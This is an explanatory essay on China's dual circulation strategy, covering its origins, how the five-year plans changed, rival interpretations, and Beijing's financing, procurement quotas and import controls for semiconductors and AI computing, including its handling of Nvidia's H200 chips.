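# China's dual circulation strategy and self-reliance in AI and semiconductors

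## What is dual circulation, and where did it come from?

Dual circulation (双循环) is the economic strategy that Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, set out in 2020. Under it, China relies mainly on its own economy for growth and critical technology, while domestic and foreign trade reinforce each other.

"Circulation" is the repeated movement of goods and money through an economy. Firms produce and sell goods, workers and owners earn income, households and firms spend it, and production begins again. Domestic circulation is the production, distribution and consumption that take place within China, as when a washing machine is built in Qingdao from Chinese parts and sold in Chengdu. International circulation is China's exchange of goods, capital and technology with other countries, as when a phone is assembled in Zhengzhou around an American chip and shipped to Rotterdam.

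The party calls the resulting economic model the "new development pattern" (新发展格局). In its official English version, Xi's *Move Faster to Create a New Development Dynamic* (2023) describes a pattern with "the domestic economy as the mainstay," in which the domestic economy and international engagement strengthen each other. Strictly, "dual circulation" refers only to the second half of that formula, China's interaction with the world economy, according to the translators' notes to *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most writers outside China use the phrase for the whole strategy. Official translators often write "economic flows" instead, so a search for "dual circulation" in an official English text may turn up nothing.

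### The model it replaces

In 1988 Wang Jian, a researcher at China's State Planning Commission, proposed a strategy he called the "great international circulation." China then had plenty of rural labor and little foreign currency. Under Wang's plan, coastal factories would import materials, have low-paid workers turn them into simple manufactures, and sell these abroad to earn the foreign currency needed to modernize heavy industry. Officials summarized the approach in a slogan, which Pekingnology's *In Xi's own words* explains as meaning that both ends of the production process, sourcing materials and selling products, are abroad, and that imports and exports are large.

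China's earlier reliance on foreign markets and resources worked, particularly after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Xi has credited it with raising both economic strength and living standards. Officials argue against continuing it largely because China's economy is now so big. In Qiushi's *Accelerating the Formation of a New Development Dynamic* (2025), the party leadership of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, argued that the world's largest manufacturer and goods trader can no longer rely on other countries for both its markets and its resources. It noted that large developed countries consume 70 to 80 percent of what they produce. Liu He, then vice-premier and Xi's chief economic adviser, argued in 2020 that China had depended on foreign buyers because its own people were poor, and that income per head had since passed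 $10,000.

These are serious arguments, but they don't explain the strategy's timing, because Chinese leaders had been promising to shift growth toward household spending since at least 2006. The new factor by 2020 was China's experience of having supplies cut off.

### Export controls, chokepoints and the shocks before 2020

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or requires a license for it. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American firms supplying ZTE, a telecom-equipment maker in Shenzhen. The department had found that ZTE broke a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine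 and replaced its board.

Huawei was harder to cut off. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American suppliers need a license to sell to. But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, kept making them. So in May 2020 the department extended the license requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September.

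Both cases turned on what Chinese officials call 卡脖子, a "stranglehold," and English writers a chokepoint: a technology sold by so few foreign suppliers that losing access would halt an industry. A country that loses one seller of wheat can usually buy from another at a higher price. Advanced chips are different, because the supply is narrow at several stages in a row:

- **Design software.** In 2020 three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens's Mentor unit, sold most of the programs with which engineers lay out advanced chips.
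- **Manufacturing equipment.** ASML of the Netherlands was the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. A handful of American and Japanese firms supplied most of the tools for etching, coating and inspection.
- **Leading-edge production.** Only TSMC and Samsung of South Korea made the most advanced chips to other companies' designs.

Losing a supplier at any of these stages stops production, and building a replacement takes years. Most of the equipment also relies on American technology, which is how the US government could block a Taiwanese firm's sale to a Chinese one.

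The pandemic added a shock unrelated to sanctions. In *Understanding the New Development Stage, Applying the New Development Philosophy* (Xi 2021), Xi later explained to officials why he had proposed the new pattern. On a visit to Zhejiang, an export province, he had found companies idle because foreign materials and staff could not get in and finished goods could not get out. He did not mention ZTE or Huawei in that account. Liu was a little more direct. According to *Beijing's New Economic Strategy*, an essay in *China Leadership Monitor*, he listed the problem of "having one's neck choked" among the reasons for the change, though he did not name the United States either.

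### The speech of April 10, 2020

Xi presented the idea to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the party body that steers economic policy, on April 10, 2020. Qiushi, the party's main journal, did not publish the speech until October 31, so some secondary accounts misdate it to October. The date matters when judging what prompted the strategy, because in April Washington had not yet cut Huawei off from TSMC.

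Xi's *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* covers urban planning, conservation and public health as well as circulation. Xi brings up circulation in the opening parts, where he sets four main tasks.

He listed expanding domestic demand first. China had 1.4 billion people, about 400 million of them on middle incomes, and he wanted every link from production to consumption to "rely more on the domestic market." He proposed to enlarge the middle-income group and invest more in people's skills. He argued that this was compatible with openness, because the more smoothly the home economy ran, the more strongly it would attract resources from the rest of the world. But *Beijing's New Economic Strategy* notes that neither the speech nor the party resolution that followed it contained new policies for raising household income, on which consumption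 chiefly depends.

He also asked for a backup system to give all important products and supply channels "at least one alternative source." The wording did not require that source to be Chinese, so a second foreign supplier would qualify as long as the same government could not cut off both.

Xi wanted China's strong industries to become stronger, and named high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He said China should "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" as a deterrent, though translators disagree about what he meant to deter. Xi's official English text (2021) is milder and refers to deepening "China's involvement in global industrial chains."

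Finally, Xi wanted China to repair its weak points. In sectors that bear on national security, it should build a domestic supply system capable of "self-circulation" at critical moments, so that the economy would keep running in extreme situations. This standard requires only that China be able to manage alone in an emergency, not that it make everything at home in ordinary times. Elsewhere in the speech, though, Xi called for more import substitution, the replacement of imported goods with domestic ones, "across the board," and he never said where the emergency standard ends and the general push begins. He also did not reconcile his wish to have others depend on China with his demand, a few paragraphs later, that nobody use supply chains as weapons.

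### From speech to five-year plan

The public first heard of the pattern after a May 14, 2020 meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, so many histories start there. By then it was already shaping the next five-year plan, which sets the leadership's priorities for government. Xi chaired the drafting committee, which first met three days after the April speech. A draft went out for comment in August, and the drafters added provisions on national security in response. The Central Committee adopted the resulting proposal on October 29, and the National People's Congress, China's parliament, passed the full 14th Five-Year Plan in March 2021.

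CSET's full translation, *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), devotes Part Four to dual circulation. It states that "domestic great circulation is the mainstay" and has separate articles on domestic circulation and dual circulation. The first is mostly about obstacles within China: goods that do not match what buyers want, costly logistics, and local governments that shield their own firms from competitors in other provinces. The second suggests that the government was not preparing to close its economy, since it promises to lower tariffs, import more "advanced technology, important equipment, and energy resources," diversify the sources of imports, and let foreign-funded companies join national research projects.

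Officials still read the formula in contradictory ways, and Xi rejected two of these readings in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders on January 11, 2021. He said some people quoted only the words about the domestic economy and wanted China to retreat sharply from its opening to the world, while others quoted only the words about mutual reinforcement and clung to the old model of relying on foreign inputs and foreign markets.

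He also said the essence of the pattern was "a high level of self-reliance." His reasons were partly economic: labor was getting more expensive, natural resources and the environment had reached their limits, and growth would have to come from science and technology. Pekingnology reasonably concludes from the passage that Beijing would have pushed for homegrown technology even without American restrictions. The restrictions made the push more urgent and helped shape its direction.

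Xi criticized some projects pursued in the name of self-reliance. His list of eight misunderstandings of dual circulation included responding to technological bottlenecks by trying to do everything oneself, which led to duplicated effort and to extravagant projects that ignored the local industrial base and then failed. Pekingnology wrote that this recalled a collapsed chipmaking venture in Wuhan, though Xi may not have had it in mind.

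### What changed in the 15th plan

The Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and the National People's Congress approved the full text in March 2026 (USCC, *China Bulletin*, 2026). EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has published a translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which can be compared with the 14th plan.

| | 14th plan (2021–25) | 15th plan (2026–30) |
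|---|---|---|
| Contents of the part on the new development pattern | Domestic circulation; dual circulation; domestic demand | Consumption; investment; a unified national market |
| Place of dual circulation | An article of its own | A clause among the guiding principles |
| Task for domestic circulation | "Facilitate" it | Improve its "internal momentum and reliability" |
| Order of the first policy parts | Innovation, then industry | Industry, then technological self-reliance |

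The term is still used. Liang (2026), in *Deep Dive*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, writes "domestic-international dual circulation" where EUCLERA's translators put "domestic and international economic flows." But the term has become less prominent. The political scientist Minxin Pei found the same shift when he compared the two Central Committee proposals in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis* (2025). He thinks the slogan has "lost its luster" because its domestic half has disappointed. In his view, a huge market works badly without dependable law and regulation, and consumption has stayed weak.

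The 15th plan describes effective demand as "sluggish," calls the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand acute, and acknowledges "bottlenecks and blockages" in domestic circulation. These problems remain after five years in which expanding demand was supposed to be the foundation of the strategy. The planning agency gives a more positive account in Qiushi, where it says consumption contributed an average of 56.2 percent of economic growth between 2021 and 2024. But consumption can account for a large share of growth even while households remain cautious.

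The party's view of the outside world has also become more pessimistic. In 2020 the Central Committee still used the stock phrase that peace and development were the theme of the era. Pei notes that the 2025 proposal drops the phrase and adds language about resisting sanctions. The party now also speaks of a "new security pattern" meant to protect the new development pattern.

The part on technology came first among the policy parts of the 14th plan but second in the 15th, after the part on the industrial system. Pei suspects that leaders fear China will lose its lead in older industries, such as textiles, chemicals and shipbuilding, before it can compete in more advanced ones. Technology remains a priority, however. The title of the technology part now refers explicitly to self-reliance, whereas the 14th plan's version referred to "innovation-driven development". The Central Committee's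 proposal also calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a short list of core technologies, with integrated circuits at the top.

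## Is it a hedge, a growth programme or a search for leverage?

Foreign analysts disagree about what dual circulation is for. Some regard it as a hedge against losing foreign supplies, others as a plan for growth led by Chinese consumers, and others as an attempt to gain power over countries that need Chinese goods. Several hold more than one of these views, and Xi's speeches offer some support for each. But the views lead to different predictions. If China wants a hedge, it should be content with a reliable second source. If it wants consumers to lead growth, household income should rise faster than the economy, and imports should rise too. If it wants leverage, it should look for products that other countries can't easily get elsewhere, and be willing to withhold them.

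### Insurance against a cutoff

In 2020, Jude Blanchette and Andrew Polk gave the insurance reading its usual name, "hedged integration." Their commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington was titled *Dual Circulation and China's New Hedged Integration Strategy*. They argued that China would keep using foreign capital, finance and technology where it benefited, while building up its own capabilities to avoid depending too heavily on other countries. They saw this as a hedge against recessions as well as sanctions, since weak foreign demand was slowing China's recovery that year. They thought Chinese leaders saw some separation from the American economy as certain and wanted China to decouple "on its own terms."

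Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, used nearly the same words a year later, and other writers often quote him on dual circulation. But in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Pivot to the State* (2021), he was explaining why the party had tightened its control over the whole economy. His three reasons were decoupling, ideology and an aging population. He described dual circulation itself as a shift from exports to consumer demand, which would also increase the pull of China's market on other economies. That description is closer to the growth reading.

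Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the most careful case that the strategy is a hedge. In *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (2021), he argued that complete self-reliance in semiconductors is unrealistic for any country, and that China's leaders know it. He described their goal as "one of degree", in which they rearrange supply chains so that Beijing sets the terms. His argument fits Xi's request for at least one alternative source for each important product. It is also hard to disprove, because almost any import substitution would count as greater self-reliance.

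Garcia Herrero (2021), in *What is Behind China's Dual Circulation Strategy*, argued that dual circulation is mainly about reducing China's dependence on imports, whereas its earlier attempts at "rebalancing," after the 2008 financial crisis, were meant to reduce its dependence on exports. She argued that China will replace foreign goods as soon as it can make them, and expected German, Japanese and South Korean makers of machinery and parts to lose sales in China and then face Chinese competitors in other markets. A hedge would not require replacing foreign suppliers so broadly, since a Chinese factory with both a German and a Japanese supplier already has a backup.

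### What China thought it could lose

The fullest public list of China's dependencies came from Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper. In the months after the ZTE ban of April 2018, it published articles on 35 imported technologies and what would happen to Chinese industry without them. Ben Murphy analyzed the series in *Chokepoints* (2022), a brief for CSET. He found it unusual because Chinese policy documents often contain complaints that others control "key and core technologies" but rarely specify which technologies, or who controls them.

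The newspaper began with lithography machines and microchips, and later covered chip-design software and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking. But the full list in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* also includes many older technologies, such as bearing steel, milling cutters, piston pumps, underwater connectors, and the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines. Murphy judged that the most acute chokepoints were high-end electronic components and specialized steel alloys, where one or a few companies based in the United States or other democracies dominate the market.

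In many cases Chinese companies had chosen to depend on foreign suppliers. Both state-owned and private firms often put their brands and profits ahead of industrial policy, and bought from foreign suppliers they trusted because they doubted the quality of Chinese parts. This made sense for each firm, since a company that builds tunnel-boring machines, for example, saves little by buying a cheaper bearing and loses a great deal if the bearing fails underground. But it left Chinese suppliers stuck, because they could not build a record of reliability without customers. Murphy found that universities and research institutes did make breakthroughs, but that these frequently failed to reach the market.

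American export controls gave Chinese technology firms a stronger reason to buy domestic parts. Segal notes that these firms used to ignore or resist official demands for "secure and controllable" domestic technology, because they needed the best parts to compete abroad. After the measures against Huawei, choosing the best parts was no longer the safest option. Segal quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who argued that Washington had "inadvertently done more than any party directive" to draw private investment into China's own suppliers. Huawei bought stakes in more than twenty semiconductor companies within about a year and a half. Chinese components made up roughly 60 percent of its Mate 40E phone, more than double the share in the Mate 30, but the company still lacked critical chips and its revenue was falling.

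This is the best evidence that the strategy is a hedge, but it concerns companies, which had their own reasons to protect themselves. It shows little about whether the leadership wanted more than a hedge.

Murphy's brief does not give CSET's verdict on dual circulation either. CSET comments directly on the strategy in its translations. In its introduction to Xi (2020), the April speech in English, CSET says Xi wanted to reduce China's dependence on foreign trade through more consumer spending and import substitution. He also wanted other countries to depend more on Chinese technology, to dissuade them from starting trade wars, according to the same introduction. In its 2026 translation of the party's proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, CSET explains domestic circulation as "a domestic consumption-led economy." The earlier comment combines all three readings, while the later one gives only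 the growth reading.

### Making others depend on China

Matthew Johnson goes much further than CSET. In *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, he calls dual circulation the "source code" of a long confrontation with the United States. He argues that the plan was to build an economy that could keep running under pressure while the rest of the world grew more dependent on it, and that analysts who expected either consumer-led growth or a "fortress China" misread the strategy.

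Johnson does not think China wants to stop trading. He quotes Kong Dan, a former chairman of the state investment group CITIC, who said in 2020 that dual circulation "certainly does not mean" a return to the closed economy of the past. China lacks too many natural resources to close its economy, and it could not use the threat of withholding exports as leverage if it sold nothing abroad.

China has the means to put pressure on other countries, and it has used them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts American "chips" with Chinese "rocks": the United States and its allies guard the designs and know-how needed for advanced production, while China can restrict the raw materials and intermediate goods that production starts with. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) traces China's use of such restrictions to a 2010 dispute with Japan, after which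 China deepened the world's dependence on its rare-earth refineries and, in 2025, curbed exports to the United States. That dispute came a decade before dual circulation, so the strategy did not introduce this kind of pressure, and at most turned a method used in one industry into an aim for many.

Johnson's other main example is China's restrictions on imports of Australian commodities, which began in 2020. They are evidence against the view that Beijing only wants to defend itself, because Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of the pandemic but had not cut China off from anything. But China's power in that case came from the size of its market, while Johnson's theory is mostly about others' need for Chinese products.

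The hedge and the search for leverage may be hard to separate in practice. Segal observes that Chinese leaders treat other economies' dependence on China as a form of self-reliance, which makes sense if the threat of retaliation keeps supplies coming. Yu (2025), in *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, written for Chatham House, similarly finds that the new plan reflects a belief that power depends on both openness and the ability "to close the gates when necessary." The same refinery can make China harder to sanction and better able to sanction others. One sentence of Xi's April 2020 speech bears directly on whether he wanted this power for retaliation or for first use.

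### What did Xi want to deter?

After calling for international production chains to depend more on China, Xi said this should result in 对外方人为断供的强有力反制和威慑能力. The English versions disagree about who is cutting off whom:

| Version | Wording | Who cuts off supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, translation hosted by CSIS | "deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners" | China |
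| Xi, official English text | "deterrent against attempts by other countries to sever our supply chains" | Foreigners |
| Johnson | "deterrent capability against deliberate supply disruptions from foreign countries" | Foreigners |
| Segal, quoting The New York Times | "deterrent capability for foreign parties to artificially cut off supply" | Foreigners |

The grammar favors the last three. In this construction, 对 means roughly "against," and the words between it and 的 normally name what the capability is directed at. Here those words are 外方 (foreign parties), 人为 (artificially or deliberately) and 断供 (cut off supply). Together they describe foreigners deliberately cutting off supply, and China's capability is the response.

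The CSIS-hosted version depends on ending the phrase after "foreign parties" and reading "artificially cutting off supply" as something China would do. This is possible because written Chinese does not mark where such a phrase ends, but the wording makes it less likely. 反制 means to counter something, which implies that the other side acted first. 人为 ("artificially") usually suggests improper interference in a context like this, so it would be an odd word for Xi to use about his own policy. The official translation also counts against the CSIS-hosted version, but it is weaker evidence because it softens other parts of the same sentence.

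The CSIS-hosted text appears to be CSET's translation, because both have the same typing error in the first paragraph. But in its own introduction, CSET says Xi wanted to dissuade others from trade wars, which is closer to the defensive reading.

So the sentence shows that Xi wanted other countries to depend on China and saw that dependence as something he could use against them if needed, but not that he planned to cut them off without provocation. Johnson translates the sentence as defensive but concludes, based on what China did later, that the speech also called for leverage to "inflict" coercion.

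### Plans older than the chip controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all buyers in China in October 2022, two and a half years after Xi's speech. Dual circulation therefore can't have been a response to those controls, although the earlier actions against ZTE and Huawei may well have influenced it.

The wish for self-reliance is older still. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst speaking for herself, traced it to a national campaign that Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, launched in 2006 to speed up "indigenous innovation" and reduce reliance on foreign technology. The next big step was Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan covering ten industries. Garcia Herrero points out that Western governments were still fully engaged with China at the time. Like Pekingnology, she thinks Beijing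 would have sought self-reliance anyway, though less aggressively.

MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, similarly concluded that Xi's ambitions for technological self-reliance had "long been set in stone." It based this on a speech he gave to scientists in May 2018, which Qiushi published in 2021. The speech is weaker evidence than the plans of 2006 and 2015, because Xi gave it about six weeks after the ZTE ban.

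This history shows that China wanted to rely less on foreign technology even before Washington took it away, which rules out the simplest defensive account. It is less useful for choosing between the other explanations, because a government can insure itself before anyone threatens it, and a poorer country has good economic reasons to want to make more valuable things. The American measures did clearly persuade Chinese companies to cooperate.

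### Can households lead?

Liang, an economist at Willamette University, makes the best recent case that dual circulation is about growth, and rejects the idea of "decoupling on China's own terms" as a Western misreading. Liang argues that provincial protectionism leaves China with too many similar factories and destructive price wars. In a unified market, resources would move to better firms, and a family in inland Guizhou could buy cheaper goods from coastal Guangdong. Investment in health care, education and other services would create jobs and give households more to spend their money on. Liang adds that a country preparing to withdraw from the world would be unlikely to import $2.58 trillion of goods, as China did in 2025, or invest $174 billion abroad.

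The most important evidence for this view is the rise in household consumption, which Liang reports went from 35 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 40 percent in 2024. Final consumption rose from 49.9 percent in 2010 to 56.7 percent in 2025, but that measure also includes government spending on services such as schools and clinics, so it can rise without households buying more.

Most of the increase in household consumption's share of GDP since 2010 came before the strategy. Magnus (2020), in *Xi's Dual Circulation Strategy*, puts the share at 34.6 percent in 2010, a little over 39 percent from 2016 to 2018, and 38.8 percent in 2019. It then rose only about one percentage point, to 40 percent, by 2024, so about four-fifths of the increase came before Xi announced the strategy. Measuring from 2020 might show a larger gain, because Magnus expected the pandemic to lower the share that year, but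 part of that gain would be recovery from lockdowns. The share is still below the 45 percent of the early 2000s and well below the US share of about two-thirds.

Magnus, an economist at the SOAS China Institute in London, had predicted something like this. Households cannot spend a larger share of national income unless they receive more of it or save less. That would mean higher wages relative to profits, less inequality, and a better safety net, especially for the roughly 270 million migrant workers, many of whom lack the urban registration needed for full access to public schools, housing and health care. Each of these changes moves income or power away from the state and its companies, and Magnus doubted that Xi would accept that. Yu finds that the framework for the 15th plan still puts investment in infrastructure ahead of subsidies for consumers, in the hope that the investment will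 create jobs and raise wages.

There is a further difficulty, which Magnus takes from Michael Pettis and Matthew Klein's book *Trade Wars Are Class Wars* (2020). Chinese exporters are competitive partly because their workers receive a small share of the value they produce. Higher pay would help domestic circulation and hurt international circulation. The national accounts express the same tension. A country's saving is whatever it produces and does not consume, and the part that it does not invest at home must go abroad:

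saving − investment = exports − imports

If Chinese households and the government consume more, saving falls, and the trade surplus shrinks unless investment falls as well. Magnus concluded that the two halves of dual circulation are "in effect incompatible." That is slightly too strong, because a country that builds fewer apartments can consume more and still keep its surplus. But a strategy that replaced foreign buyers with Chinese consumers should have reduced the surplus over time.

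China's goods surplus instead more than doubled, from a little over half a trillion dollars in 2020 to about $1.19 trillion in 2025, the largest on record, according to Chinese customs data. Liang's import figure is accurate, but exports in 2025 came to about $3.77 trillion. According to Garcia Herrero, Xi told a meeting of social scientists in August 2020 that the current account surplus, a broader measure that includes services and investment income, was in structural decline. Blanchette and Polk also thought that even a small move away from exports could reshape world trade. They were more accurate in warning that high-end Chinese manufacturing might disrupt more industries, as it already had in solar panels and batteries.

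Weak demand at home helps explain the surplus. Batson's *Real talk about the exchange rate* reports that the yuan's value against the currencies of China's trading partners, adjusted for differences in prices, has fallen 14 percent since its 2022 peak. The fall came entirely from prices staying roughly flat in China while they rose elsewhere, which made Chinese goods cheaper for foreigners without any devaluation. Batson thinks Beijing chose this, mostly by not acting to raise prices.

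Household-led growth is therefore more a stated goal of Chinese leaders than an achievement. Garcia Herrero's prediction about imports has held up better, since the dollar value of China's imports was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, while its exports grew. Import substitution is only one possible cause, because weak spending and cheaper commodities would also lower the value of imports.

A large surplus is also a poor hedge, because it leaves Chinese factories dependent on foreign buyers. It fits the search for leverage better. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, describes export-led expansion as a path to both self-reliance and greater leverage over others. But customers can respond by limiting their reliance on any one country. Treasury & Risk's *China Warns of Fragmented Supply Chains as Trade Tensions Grow* (2026) reports that the G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that by 2030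 no single nation should supply more than 60 percent of their rare-earth imports.

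## How does Beijing apply it to chips and AI computing?

Beijing finances domestic chipmakers, steers Chinese buyers toward them, and controls exports that other countries need. The financing and purchasing rules mostly serve Xi's April 2020 goal of repairing weak points, while the export controls build on industries where China is already strong.

### Money and direction for chipmakers

The central government's main source of capital for the industry is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund." It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of about 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies instead of lending to them, so a new plant can lose money for years without missing a repayment. The first round went mainly to factories, and later rounds gave more weight to equipment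 and materials, where China depends heavily on foreign suppliers. Oversight of the early money seems to have been poor. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency began investigating the fund's general manager and several other executives.

Chipmakers also get tax breaks. Since 2020 the government has exempted companies from corporate income tax for up to ten years if they can make chips at the 28-nanometer level or finer. (The nanometer figure is a label for generations of chipmaking, and lower numbers are more advanced.)

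To coordinate all this, the party relies on what it calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), under which it directs firms, laboratories and finance together at chosen technologies. The old system produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite, for which the state was the only customer. Chips have to sell in a market and improve every year or two, so companies have a larger role in the new system. The 15th Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's translation, calls for "open competition for key projects," in which the state posts a problem and teams bid to solve it, and for "race-track" selection, in which several teams work in parallel. It also proposes prizes and subsidies that the state pays only after a project succeeds, and gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners. These methods could reduce the waste Xi complained about in 2021, though parallel teams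 duplicate some work by design.

The full plan repeats the "extraordinary measures" from the Central Committee's proposal, which EUCLERA's translators render as "unconventional." They apply to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The passage does not define the measures or give them a budget. Elsewhere the plan sets an "anticipatory" rather than binding target for national research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year. Spending grew 9.1 percent in 2025, so the target leaves room for a slowdown.

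On September 15, 2026, the industry ministry and the planning agency published a more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing. According to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan has 17 tasks and nine projects, and ranks "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its measures to strengthen basic industrial capabilities. "Full-chain" means advancing design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, equipment, materials and design software together. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the largest gaps are in advanced manufacturing, and that Chinese alternatives exist in many other segments but do not perform as well. The plan also supports AI clusters that link hundreds of thousands of chips.

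The ministry wants electronics manufacturers to earn more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) a year by 2030 and spend 3.5 percent of revenue on research and development. They earned 9.41 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 11 or 12 percent a year. But the revenue target measures the industry's size rather than its self-reliance, because it includes phones, televisions and computers, and manufacturers could reach it with foreign chips inside their products. Zhang describes the goal as an industrial system that "cannot be easily crippled, has backups, and can lead in selected areas," which is closer to Xi's emergency standard of 2020.

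### A protected home market

Subsidies can pay for a factory, but a chipmaker also needs the experience that comes from large orders. It discovers faults when customers run its chips day and night, and it learns to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, by making many of them. Chinese companies used to prefer foreign parts, so domestic suppliers did not get that experience. If the government reserves part of the market for these suppliers, they can get orders before their products are as good as foreign ones and use the revenue to develop the next version.

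This seems to be happening in chipmaking equipment. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, is testing its etching tools, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, on a 7-nanometer production line at SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Naura had recently deployed such tools at 14 nanometers. A person familiar with the work said in a Reuters report carried by GDN Online that a government requirement to use domestic equipment had sped up Naura's results by forcing it to improve.

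Chinese designers of AI chips have also gained customers. Cambricon, one of the best known, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier. American policy helped in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives three reasons why Chinese companies buy more domestic chips of older types: government pressure, fear of further foreign controls, and better domestic products. It also cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that domestic suppliers would have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026.

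It is hard to tell how strict the protection is because Beijing has published only some of the measures. The rest are known from Reuters and Bloomberg reports that cite unnamed people.

| Area | Basis | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Published rule, in force since January 2026 | A 20 percent price advantage for products made in China |
| State-funded data centers | Reuters report, November 2025 | Only domestic AI chips in new projects |
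| New or larger chip plants | Reuters report, December 2025 | At least 50 percent domestic equipment |
| National computing network | Bloomberg report on a draft, June 2026 | At least 80 percent domestic core technology |

The published procurement rule is the mildest of Beijing's measures. When a government agency compares bids, it treats a domestic offer of 100 yuan as if it were 80. Products from foreign-owned factories in China can qualify as domestic, and the rule does not cover purchases by private companies.

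The reported guidance on data centers goes much further. It applies to new projects that have received any state money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They would review projects closer to completion individually, according to investingLive's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres* (2025).

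The equipment requirement took effect earlier in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with '50% rule' imposed on local chipmakers* (2025). Companies must prove compliance through their procurement tenders, and regulators often reject plans that fall short. But StratNews Global reports that regulators make exceptions where Chinese suppliers can't provide enough, particularly for advanced production, and that one source told Reuters the eventual aim is 100 percent Chinese equipment. Because the rule is unpublished, officials can relax it quietly when a plant needs a foreign machine.

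### The national computing network

The computing network could become the largest source of protected demand. The 15th plan calls for a "nationwide integrated computing network" with common standards and a platform to monitor and schedule computing power, so that a company in Shanghai could run a job in Inner Mongolia. A top-level decision in April 2026 put the network among six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water and electricity, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). By June, China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second), up 177 percent in a year.

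The quota for domestic chips comes from a draft by the planning agency, not from these published accounts of the network. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report on the draft. Under the draft, China would spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and join its scattered data centers into one grid by 2028. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the grid, and Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

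If half of that budget went to core technology, the domestic share would be at least 800 billion yuan, more than all three rounds of the Big Fund. Chipmakers would also receive the money through sales, so they would be paid only if they delivered working products. But the quota doesn't itself give factories the ability to make the chips, and James (2026) points out in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited domestic output could delay the 2028 target.

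### The H200: a few in, most kept out

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip shows how it decides what to import. Nvidia has newer processors, but Chinese chips have yet to match the H200 for training AI models. Washington barred its sale to China until President Trump, after meeting Xi in 2025, said he would allow sales to approved customers. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications individually. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By May the US had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

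After that, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information, a technology publication, reported that month that Chinese officials would permit limited purchases for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models.

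The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing licensed imports case by case and that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them but can't supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

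People familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

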